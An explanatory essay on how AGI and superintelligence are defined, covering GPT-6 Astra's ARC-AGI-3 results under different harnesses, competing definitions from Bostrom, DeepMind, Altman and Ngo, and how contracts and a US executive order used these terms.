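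Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected that no definition or measure is stable enough to judge Astra by. She questioned OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" by asking, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" She concluded that Astra had not achieved AGI. But her argument supports only a weaker conclusion, that neither Brockman nor his critics can show whether Astra is an AGI if nobody has an adequate measure.

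### A game without instructions

The best evidence on either side came from ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the test run by François Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize. On the day of the release, Brockman posted that the test was "now saturated", meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish strong models.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to try actions to see what they do, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to win each level. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Another has coloured mechanisms that the player lengthens, shortens and rotates. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how few actions they use.

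To find out how many actions people need, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public who were not selected for puzzle skill. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines the human baseline for each level as the median number of actions among the players who completed it. If five people finish a level in 20, 30, 40, 60 and 200 actions, the baseline is 40. Players who don't finish a level aren't counted, so the baseline is probably harder to beat than the typical player.

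Counting actions suits Chollet's definition because each action gives the player more experience with the game. But the count leaves out what the model learned in training and what the human players learned growing up.

ARC Prize ran Astra with two different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information and determines what it can remember. The standard harness is the same for every company's model. Between requests, the model keeps only the notes it has chosen to write. Astra's notes were terse, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position in one game. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and condenses long conversations.

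| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

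Neither harness quite matches the conditions the human players had. People could remember things from one move to the next, which Astra could do only with the adapter, but they had no scratch pad, which Astra had even in the standard harness. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, while the standard harness is fairer for comparing models. Comparing one model's score with the adapter to another's without it is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news stories, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% with the adapter beside the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large jump from Sol's 7.8%.

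In the adapter run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people even after it learned to finish the games, and it acknowledges that the opposite happened.

### Why ARC Prize withheld the name

ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." When it launched the test, it had already said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games in the test cover only a small part of that. Their rules are fixed, the same action always has the same effect, and each game has a definite end. Learning to run a school or comfort a grieving friend is different, because the goal is unclear and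 other people react unpredictably.

ARC Prize's second reason for caution was Astra's score of 62.7% in the standard harness. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in that set-up.

Astra also isn't the only model reported to reach a near-perfect score. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, went from 30.2% to clearing every level when run in a harness built by Nvidia. If a score of 99.9% makes Astra an AGI, Claude Opus 5 in Nvidia's harness should count as one too. Anyone making this argument should also say whether the AGI is the model alone or the model with its harness, since the two can score very differently.

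### Five verdicts on Astra

ARC Prize has published its verdict. The other four in this table are inferences from published test results.

| Definition | Is Astra an AGI? | Basis | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work (OpenAI's charter) | Undecided | Inference | Human results on the same work, weighted by its value |
| Rank among skilled adults (DeepMind levels) | Undecided | Inference | A list of tasks, and Astra's percentile on each |
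| Tests of mental ability | Probably no | Inference | Scores in all ten domains |
| Learning from little | Undecided | Published by ARC Prize | Tests of open-ended learning |
| Every computable environment | Undecided | Inference | A pass mark, and a way to estimate the score |

**Paid work.** OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer use. The previous model scored 18.1% and 53.6%. The charter's standard is whether a system outperforms people, but the announcement gives no human scores for these tests, so we can't tell whether 41.4% is better or worse than professionals would score.

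Other evidence is mixed. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, found that Astra scored roughly 80 Elo points below its predecessor on a set of tasks weighted by economic value. In chess, a player with an 80-point lead can expect to score about 61% of the available points. If physical work counts and makes up a large enough share of the total, Astra does not qualify, because it can't do jobs such as bricklaying.

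Brockman may not have had the charter in mind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, presents Brockman's remarks alongside the looser phrase "generally smarter than humans". That phrase comes with no test, so his claim that AGI has arrived is an opinion that no result could disprove.

**Rank among skilled adults.** At its best, Astra is far above the median professional. It helped prove that there are infinitely many pairs of prime numbers at most 186 apart, an advance on a long-standing problem for which the best published bound was 240. But on the DeepMind scale, brilliance in one field doesn't offset weakness in another. Artificial Analysis found that Astra's hallucination rate, or rate of making things up, was still 51% on its test of factual knowledge, down from 92%. It also found that the model had become worse at banking support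 and at reasoning over long texts.

Astra may well be a Competent AGI, and it seems closer to meeting this definition than the other four. Confirming that it does would take a list of tasks and results from skilled adults on each. Astra is already an AGI by the looser standard that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig applied to the chatbots of 2023.

**Tests of mental ability.** Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks in ten domains, and GPT-5 got none for storing new memories. Astra might do better because an experimental feature in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, lets it keep notes through a long job and search earlier parts of the work. Whether that counts as memory is debatable. Someone with amnesia can manage well with a notebook, but a psychologist testing their memory would take the notebook away. Even if the notes earned full marks, Astra would not qualify as AGI under this definition if it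 lost a single point in any other domain. It could lose that point through one of the childish failures Walsh expects, if the failure fell within the ten domains.

**Learning from little.** ARC Prize left open whether Astra is an AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Astra has learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people who finish them, and the foundation is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself. Passing those tests would strengthen the case, but "any skill a human can" covers so many skills that testers could only ever check a sample.

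**Every computable environment.** ARC-AGI-3 resembles the test that Legg and Hutter's formula describes. Each game is a simulated environment with fairly short rules, so the formula would give it more weight than most. Astra's results therefore suggest a high score. But people designed these games for people to solve, so they are a poor sample of everything a computer could simulate.

Four of the verdicts are undecided, for different reasons. Researchers could make progress on the first two by giving professionals the same tasks as Astra, once they agree on the tasks. Legg and Hutter's formula has no pass mark, and no experiment can supply one because someone has to choose it.

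### An earlier comparison

In June 2026, three months before Astra's release, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested a different claim against several families of definition in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. The claim was that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many individual cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones wrote it to represent typical arguments from 2023 to 2025 and judged it on evidence from 2024 and 2025.

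The paper introduces a framework called DAF-AGI. It rates definitions by how well they could settle a public dispute, and leaves aside whether they capture what intelligence really is. Each definition gets a rating of high, partial or low on five criteria:

- **Testability:** competent people could run the test and agree on the outcome.
- **Generality:** the system must succeed across different domains fixed in advance, or at tasks for which nobody prepared it.
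- **Autonomy:** the definition makes clear whether the system has to act on its own. Either answer can earn a high rating, but silence can't.
- **Comparison:** it specifies which people, or what other standard, the system must match.
- **Stability:** results stay comparable over time, and nobody can change the rule after seeing them.

| Family of definition | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Were the systems AGI? |
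|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if one accepts the tasks |
| Paid work | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided |
| DeepMind levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No |
| Tests of mental ability | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Learning from little | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

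Aguilera Briones also considered the view that nobody can or should fix a single definition of AGI. People who hold this view refuse to answer yes or no when asked whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

The only family of definitions that could certify the claim has the worst ratings, partly because of the paper's method. The other four rows rate published definitions. For the first row, Aguilera Briones assembled a definition from common ways of speaking, and acknowledges that nobody had proposed that exact text. Because those ways of speaking are loose, the resulting definition was likely to be rated as loose too. A company could define AGI by performance and get much better ratings if it named its tasks, comparison group and pass mark in advance.

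The paper's analysis of the phrase "well-educated adult" is more convincing. Beating such an adult at many tasks is a fairly low standard, since the person making the claim can choose the tasks, while matching the same adult in every mental ability is a very high one. Calling Astra "generally smarter than humans" because of its best scores risks treating success on the first standard as success on the second.

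Part of the evidence is already out of date. Aguilera Briones answered no under the learning definition because the best entry in a 2025 competition scored only 24% on ARC-AGI-2, the earlier puzzle test. OpenAI reports 95.0% for Astra. ARC Prize still has not changed its answer to yes. It announced beforehand that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not settle the matter, but critics may suspect that it raises the standard whenever a model gets close to meeting it. It does replace its tests as models improve, and scores on one version can't be compared directly with scores on the next, which is why Aguilera Briones rates the definition only partial for stability.

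### Who writes the definition and who certifies the result

The framework adds an audit with five questions: who wrote the definition, who stands to gain from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal the decision, and who may change the rule. The audit produces no rating, because a definition can be sound even if its author profits from it.

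Aguilera Briones found that OpenAI wrote its charter's definition of AGI and could gain from either declaring AGI or putting it off, that nobody is responsible for certifying that AGI has been reached, and that outsiders have no way to appeal. ARC Prize does better because it is a non-profit that publishes its tests and discloses its prize incentives, though it keeps control of which tasks the tests include.

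The audit raises concerns about Astra because OpenAI wrote the definitions of AGI that its president's remarks called to mind, built the model, and ran most of the tests in the announcement. Fortune found that five of the published figures changed after the announcement appeared, according to The Next Web. Astra's hallucination rate on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back again, and a rival model's score on a mathematics test fell from 87.8% to 78% before settling at 83%. OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, which may be true, but outsiders can't rerun an internal test to check. An independent body scored ARC-AGI-3 and disagreed with OpenAI about what the result meant.

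DAF-AGI has a similar weakness. Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, wrote the criteria, composed the claim and gave all the ratings, and acknowledges this, adding that wider use of the framework would benefit its author professionally. Another reader might well rate some definitions differently. For example, the tests of mental ability get a high rating for testability because testers can repeat the procedure and get the same result, but a stricter judge could call their testability partial because tests made for people may not suit machines. Aguilera Briones invites others to check the ratings by having several people apply the rating rules to the definitions separately and seeing how often they agree.

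## What separates superintelligence from AGI

People use "superintelligence" as loosely as "AGI", though a machine far above human level should be easier to recognise than AGI. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, report that writers often treat "AGI", "superintelligence" and Good's "ultraintelligence" as interchangeable. They would reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond the best human brains in virtually all domains, and "ultraintelligence" for AI that can also improve its own design. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that a superintelligent system can potentially set its own goals. If that were a requirement, a machine that outthought everybody but worked only on the questions people gave it would not qualify.

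### Bostrom's definition and its three forms

Most later definitions derive from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. An "intellect" can be a computer program, a simulated brain or an organisation. Bostrom distinguishes between speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on these forms, compares them to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better ones.

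A speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A simulated engineer running a thousand times faster than a living one would do ten years of design work in less than four days. A one-minute wait for an answer from the outside world would feel to her like almost seventeen hours.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing thinker or organisation across many general domains. One example would be a million AI chemists who divide up a list of possible drugs and immediately share each result. This works best when a task splits into parts. The guide notes that a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at normal speed would find it only slightly sooner than one.

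A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster at the things they can do. Bostrom explains the idea by comparing people with other animals. A chimpanzee would not learn to prove theorems even with a thousand years of practice. Such a machine might see how hundreds of genes interact to cause a disease as easily as a person recognises a face.

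Bostrom adds that the forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly, but each could eventually achieve what the others can because it could build them. For example, a mind that thinks fast enough could design one better than itself.

### Exceeding whom, on what, and by how much

Bostrom's wording leaves open whether the machine has to exceed a typical person, the best person in each domain, or everyone working together. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* argues that there is no single human level, because people differ so much at any kind of mental work. It defines "full" AGI as a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no human does. It reserves "superintelligence" for AI that outperforms collective human expertise. Someone who compares the machine with individual people could reasonably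 call this full AGI a superintelligence.

Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains of interest" excludes a chess engine, but it doesn't specify how many exceptions a system may have or whose interests count. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* makes a more basic objection, that Bostrom spends little time defining intelligence and uses three different conceptions of it. This matters less because his definition of superintelligence refers to performance, which people can compare without agreeing on what produces it.

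The hardest part of defining superintelligence is specifying how far it must exceed human ability, because "greatly" is vague. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo measures this in human working time. He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t for each. A one-minute AGI would outdo them at answering questions about a short passage, and a one-month AGI at writing a large piece of software. He extends the definition to groups, so a (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together for time t. He usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a (one year, eight billion)-AGI, which outperforms all of humanity working together for a year.

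A commenter on *The three AI pills* argues that superintelligence should be defined by technological maturity, roughly the point at which nearly every possible technology exists, rather than by comparison with humans. The commenter considers the ability to do all human jobs closer to AGI. Defining superintelligence this way would set a very high threshold, but nobody has a list of all possible technologies to check whether it has been met.

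### Ten thousand experts and the year 2010

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed the most detailed standard. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "AGI" for a system roughly as intelligent as a single human, at the median level on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with "Competent AGI" on the earlier DeepMind scale, but the two standards differ because that scale compares a system only with people who have the relevant skill. The mistake matters little here because their standard for superintelligence is far above both.

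Under this definition, an ASI outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks. The comparison group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem using the technology and knowledge available in 2010. The ASI must reliably do better, and should need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With 30,000 experts, it would have to outdo 300,000 person-years of skilled work within a year.

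Genewein and colleagues compare the machine's work with the best result the human group could achieve, whether from one brilliant member or a team of the ideal size. If the task is to write a sonnet, they compare the machine's sonnet with one by the best poet available rather than one written jointly by 30,000 people.

They fix the year because people become more capable as their tools improve, so a standard based on human performance keeps rising. At the extreme, people could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and handing it the task. They say experts limited to 2010 technology could not do this in ten years. The record of the 2010s supports this, since the world's AI researchers could use the new technology developed during the decade, and their language models were still far short of AGI at the end of it.

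Comparing a system with experts from a fixed year also has a drawback. By 2050, ordinary teams with good tools might routinely outperform the imagined experts of 2010, so a system could qualify as an ASI without being better than the people around it.

Nobody can run the comparison, because it would take thousands of people cut off from modern technology a decade of work for each task. Genewein and colleagues offer it as a characterisation and say they don't need a sharp threshold. It still gives people far more to argue about than "greatly exceeds" does. Richard Ngo's standard of eight billion people working for a year allows far more working hours than 30,000 people have in ten years, but it leaves less time for research that can't be hurried by adding people, such as a study that follows patients for a decade.

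Genewein and colleagues considered and rejected another definition, which they call "human obsolescence". Under it, a system is an ASI if a large group of people working with it does no better than the system alone. In chess, for example, a strong player with a computer could still beat a computer playing by itself for some years after Deep Blue's victory in 1997, but today's best engines gain almost nothing from a grandmaster's advice.

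There are two reasons to reject the definition. It sets a higher standard, perhaps a much higher one, if people can still contribute to AI systems that are already far beyond them. The name is also misleading, because even if people could contribute no more thinking, somebody would still have to want the results and decide which ones were worth having.

Universal AI, an idealised agent called AIXI, is at the top of the scale. It begins with every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives the simpler ones more weight. After each observation, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted it, then takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward. No agent can score higher on Legg and Hutter's formula, although a specialised program may beat AIXI at a particular task. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so real systems can only approximate it. The mathematics doesn't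 define the point below AIXI where AGI ends and ASI begins.

### A better president than any person

Sam Altman gave a much more concrete definition in an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*. He suggested that people agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by", as Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* reported, and define superintelligence properly this time. His "candidate definition" was a system that can do a better job as president of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory than any person can, even with AI's help.

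These jobs make a good test because they are so broad. A president has to weigh evidence, judge people, negotiate and plan years ahead, so a system with one serious weakness would probably fail. But a system only has to outperform one person at a time, by any margin. A system slightly better than the best chief executive would pass Altman's test while falling far short of 30,000 experts.

It would also be hard to tell whether a system had passed. Nobody can run the same presidency twice, once with a person and once with a machine, and voters disagree about whether past presidents did a good job. Company profits are easier to measure, but they also depend on luck and on what competitors do.

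The phrase about AI assistance causes a subtler problem, because Altman doesn't specify which AI the person may use. If it is the system under test, the person can do at least as well as the system by following all its advice. The system then outperforms the person only when the person makes things worse by overruling it, which brings the test close to the "human obsolescence" definition. If the person has to use a weaker AI, the standard rises with every new assistant. Genewein and colleagues fixed the year at 2010 to avoid a rising standard.

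Altman has also used other standards. In September 2025 he told the German newspaper Die Welt that AI would start to feel like superintelligence once it could make scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own" (Fortune, 2025). Taken literally, this is a low bar. In the 1970s mathematicians used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem by checking a huge number of cases, a mental task that the economist Noah Smith, in an Asia Times essay, says humans couldn't do. In February 2026 Altman again compared superintelligence with a chief executive, telling an audience in New Delhi that it would at some point do the job better than any executive, "certainly me" (Angelo, 2026).

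OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a policy paper from April 2026, defines superintelligence as systems that outperform the smartest humans even when those humans have AI to help them, according to The Decoder. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, describes the same paper but leaves out the condition about AI help. A machine that beats every unaided person but loses to a good scientist using AI tools would be a superintelligence under her version but not under OpenAI's.

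### Four hard cases

The verdicts on AlphaFold and on the system that is an expert in every field come from Genewein and colleagues. The others in this table are based on the definitions as worded.

| Case | Bostrom | DeepMind | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | No | No |
| A person sped up a thousandfold | Yes | Probably no | Unclear |
| A million copies of a median-level AGI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
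| Expert level in every field, above it in none | Depends on who "humans" are | No, but close | No |

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person can, but it can do nothing else. All three definitions exclude it because they require breadth. A bundle of ten thousand such programs, each the best in its own domain, would be harder to exclude. But its makers could only include programs for tasks they had thought of, so it would fail on new kinds of problems.

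**The sped-up person** fits Bostrom's speed form of superintelligence exactly. She would gain a thousand years of thinking time every calendar year, but the imagined experts have 300,000 between them, so she would need to think 300 times faster still to match their hours. She would also have only one person's talents, and extra time might never give her the insight of the best mathematician in the group. Some work would not speed up at all. Genewein and colleagues list real time among the basic limits on any ASI, since biological organisms, economies and societies change at their own pace and are often too complex to simulate. As a chief executive, she could do six weeks of preparation in the hour before a meeting, which would help, but it would not turn a poor judge of character into a good one.

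A million copies of an AGI might not amount to a superintelligence. Walmart employs about two million people and isn't considered superintelligent. Unlike employees, though, the copies could share memories directly, and a single manager could in effect talk to all of them. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group gains when its members are all alike, since human teams benefit from having different specialists.

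In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, readers debate whether numbers can replace talent. One notes that Europe had less than a sixth of its present population in 1700 and still produced Newton, and that today's far larger number of trained composers has not produced a thousand Mozarts. By his count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. Another reader, who works on graphene, replies that the easy discoveries are gone. The first experiment on the material was simple and won a Nobel Prize, while a publishable one now takes extraordinary skill. If he is right, output per scientist fell because the problems got harder, and a million extra researchers might still achieve a lot.

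Speed could determine whether a large group of human-level systems counts as an ASI. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of such systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, and find it hard to deny that together they would be an ASI. The case is much weaker for a million copies running at ordinary human speed.

Genewein and colleagues say an AI that is an expert in every field would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but they place it between their definitions of AGI and ASI. It would greatly exceed any one person, because nobody is an expert in everything. But it would only equal the specialists in each field, so it would not exceed humans there if the comparison is with the best humans. It would fail Altman's test because it would only match the best executives, who could also use AI to do better.

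This system might not stay between AGI and superintelligence for long. Some of the best ideas connect fields whose experts rarely meet. A reader of Noah Smith's essay gives the example of Fermat's last theorem, which Andrew Wiles could prove only because Gerhard Frey had noticed a link between the problem and a distant area of mathematics. A system that knew every field equally well could look for such links everywhere. It might therefore be better than all human experts at combining fields, even if it wasn't better than them in any single field.

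### The argument that there is no boundary

Some people think it is a mistake to look for a boundary, because anything that deserved to be called AGI would already be superintelligent. Their argument starts from the unevenness of AI's abilities. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* says that AI can outperform the smartest humans in some of the hardest intellectual competitions but is still "spikey", with serious weaknesses. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. Richard Ngo similarly expects the first systems that can match experts on work lasting a hundred days to be far better than any human on work that takes one day.

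Under a strict definition of AGI, a system qualifies only when it reaches human level at everything, including whatever it does worst. By the time its weakest skill reaches that level, its other skills will already be superhuman.

The next step in the argument is that an AGI would be software, so its owner could copy it together with everything it had learned, pause it, or run it on faster machines. According to *Superintelligence 5*, the components of a digital mind could operate ten million times faster than neurons. Genewein and colleagues describe a project in which AI helped move a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The first strict AGI would therefore be superhuman at most things, equal to people at the rest, faster at nearly all of them, and available in as many copies as anyone wanted. It would seem to be a superintelligence already.

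Smith goes further and argues that superintelligence is already here. In his view, AI needed only roughly human-level language and reasoning, because computers already had superhuman speed and memory. AI can read a whole scientific literature in minutes. In one experiment, GPT-5 directed an automated laboratory that tested 6,000 combinations in each round, while a human researcher might test 20 or 30 in a good month. Smith dismisses the objection that AI still has weak spots, because humans have them too and are still considered intelligent. Chimpanzees beat us at some memory tasks, and rabbits hear better than we do.

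The evidence for jaggedness is strong, but the other steps are less certain. Running an AGI faster or copying it requires no new invention, but someone has to pay for the computers. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year if current trends continue. With a fourfold drop each year, a task that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand in ten years. In an extreme case, the first AGI might need a billion dollars of computing to do one person's work for a year. A million copies would then cost several times the world's annual economic output, but ten years later they would cost about a billion dollars altogether. Until costs fell far enough, nobody could afford to copy the AGI on a large scale, and it would not be a superintelligence under DeepMind's definition. There would be no such delay if the first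 AGI were cheap to run.

The argument also works only if AGI is defined strictly and superintelligence leniently. DeepMind's definition requires an AGI to reach the median at most tasks, so it can still be worse than people at some. Even a strictly defined AGI might only equal people in many important domains, whereas Bostrom requires a superintelligence to greatly exceed them in virtually all.

Smith himself thinks AI may never get much better than the most thoughtful humans at judgement, intuition and conversation, because people may already be close to the limit of what anyone can do there. Such an AI would surpass every mathematician but choose restaurants about as well as a sensible friend. It would be an AGI under a strict definition but not a superintelligence, because it would not greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains. The terms therefore differ in meaning even if Smith is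 right about everything else.

### Different regions on one scale

AGI and ASI can be clearly different even if AI improves smoothly from one to the other, just as some people are clearly tall and others clearly aren't, though no exact height separates them. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum and leave the exact thresholds open, because their argument depends only on there being a large difference between an AGI and an ASI.

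Bostrom also divides the path to superintelligence into stages. As *Superintelligence 6* summarises his model, machine intelligence first passes human level and then reaches a "crossover", after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. Later a single system becomes as capable as the whole of human civilisation, and after that comes "strong superintelligence". At least the crossover marks a change in what drives progress. If human researchers stopped working before it, progress would slow to a fraction of its speed, but after it progress would mostly continue without them.

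AI's uneven capabilities may spread the stages further apart. The policy researcher Helen Toner notes that if AI had advanced smoothly from the level of a preschooler to a PhD graduate, it might have met all the definitions of AGI at about the same time. Because its progress is uneven, it could meet one definition long before the next. The same should be true of superintelligence. A system might make discoveries beyond any human's ability years before it could run a company better than any executive.

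How much the distinction matters in practice depends on how long those gaps last. If AI systems that can do AI research soon build much better ones, the period between AGI and ASI could be too short for anyone to respond. If training runs, experiments and new chip factories keep taking time, the period could last decades. Genewein and colleagues think nobody can yet tell which will happen. People living through the change might not notice it. Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion, believes superintelligence has arrived and that most people missed it because it was "kind of incremental".

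### Better equipment or a different kind of mind

Another objection is that such machines would be powerful but not more intelligent than people. Critics argue that faster processing, a larger memory and a million copies are all improvements in equipment, so a superintelligence would think as people do, only with better resources. A crane lifts more than a person can, but it is still lifting, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic without having a superior mind. The critics add that an expert can explain any idea to a motivated learner who has enough time, so no thought should be permanently beyond human reach.

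Bostrom's definition includes speed superintelligence, an ordinary mind that runs faster, because it concerns performance and not how a system achieves it. A company could lose every contract to a sped-up competitor even if that competitor thought in a familiar way. A calculator isn't superintelligent because its abilities are too narrow. A machine that beat everyone at every mental task as easily as a calculator beats them at sums would be a superintelligence by any of these definitions.

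The claim about explanation holds only if time is unlimited. Suppose a machine found a proof that would take a person ten thousand years to follow. A person could understand it in principle, but no one would live long enough to do so. That is enough to meet Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence, which only requires doing things that people can't do in practice.

The critics have a stronger argument when they ask for evidence that minds of a really different kind are possible. The gap between chimpanzees and people shows that a less capable mind can differ in kind from ours, but it doesn't follow that a more capable one could. The answer matters for supervising these systems. If an AI only thinks faster than people, they can check a sample of its work by going through it slowly, but this won't help if the AI uses concepts that humans can't grasp in a lifetime.

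A difference in equipment may also be hard to separate from a difference in kind. Genewein and colleagues discuss the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep and simple models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine that can take in whole libraries has less need to simplify, and might never learn to do it as people do. In that case, better equipment would itself produce a different kind of mind, though not necessarily a better one.

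## What contracts and laws did with the words

People who draft contracts and laws have less freedom than researchers to leave the border between AGI and superintelligence open, because a company may lose its rights, or an engineer may go to prison, depending on which side a machine falls. From 2019, OpenAI and Microsoft tied commercial rights to the word "AGI". In September 2026, President Donald Trump and two members of Congress put forward legal definitions of "superintelligence" within a week of each other, and the two definitions had very little in common.

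### How a calendar replaced AGI

In July 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which needed money for computing power. OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and made Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, collects the later wordings of the clause and explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

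This fitted OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone, because no investor would hold a licence to sell the most powerful systems. But OpenAI's charter defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, without saying how to test for that or who would decide. In 2023 the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI's board paying investors their capped returns, saying "bye" and going off to run a superintelligence for humanity. The investors in his story "had no legal recourse", because they had accepted those terms.

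In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed the previous year that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors could claim, about 100 billion dollars. The figure came from the limit on those investors' returns, not from a theory of intelligence. It made commercial sense because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could afford to pay its early backers in full. But it does not work as a definition of AGI, since several companies have earned more than 100 billion dollars from phones or oil.

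Even the profit threshold was less clear than it looked, because the reported wording required only that a system be able to generate the profits. Suppose OpenAI had earned 5 billion dollars from a system and forecast another 120 billion over ten years. OpenAI could have argued that the system was an AGI, and Microsoft could have replied that the forecast was too optimistic. An accountant could not have settled the dispute, because most of the profits had not yet been earned.

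In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an "independent expert panel" would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, so Microsoft no longer had to rely on OpenAI's judgment alone. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first, so they had a final date that didn't depend on how anyone defined AGI.

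The panel could reject a premature claim of AGI but could not act if OpenAI kept quiet about a real one, because the process, as the companies described it, began with a declaration by OpenAI. The announcement also gave no definition for the experts to apply, so for anyone outside the two companies, "AGI" had come to mean whatever the panel would certify. That works when experts agree, but the quarrel over GPT-6 Astra suggests that the panel would have had a hard time agreeing.

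A joint statement in February 2026 confirmed that "the contractual definition of AGI" and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. The statement may have reassured investors, but it did not include the definition.

Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage of revenue and up to a fixed total. Willison and The Verge both read the quoted phrase as the end of the AGI clause. Microsoft would keep its licence through 2032, but no longer exclusively, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider.

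The new terms are far easier to apply, since anyone can check a date, but they don't depend on what OpenAI's systems can do. If OpenAI built a machine in 2028 that did every job on earth, it would still owe Microsoft its share in 2029, unless OpenAI had already reached the cap.

So when a reporter asked Greg Brockman in September 2026 whether he was formally declaring AGI, the answer made no difference to the payments or the licence. A year earlier it would have mattered financially, because a formal declaration was then the first step towards ending Microsoft's exclusive rights. Altman's view that declaring AGI would have no significance was correct as far as the Microsoft agreement goes.

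### A new name for the same machines

The US government has changed its term for artificial intelligence without changing the term's legal meaning. On 19 September 2026 Trump asked his followers on social media to choose a better name for "artificial intelligence". According to Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026), the options were "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme" Intelligence, and "Superior" won the first round with about 41% of the votes on both Truth Social and X. Three days later Trump told the United Nations that US documents would use "super intelligence", which had not been one of the options.

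His order followed on 29 September. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella reports that the order defines the new term by pointing to an existing section of the US Code. That section covers any machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives people have set.

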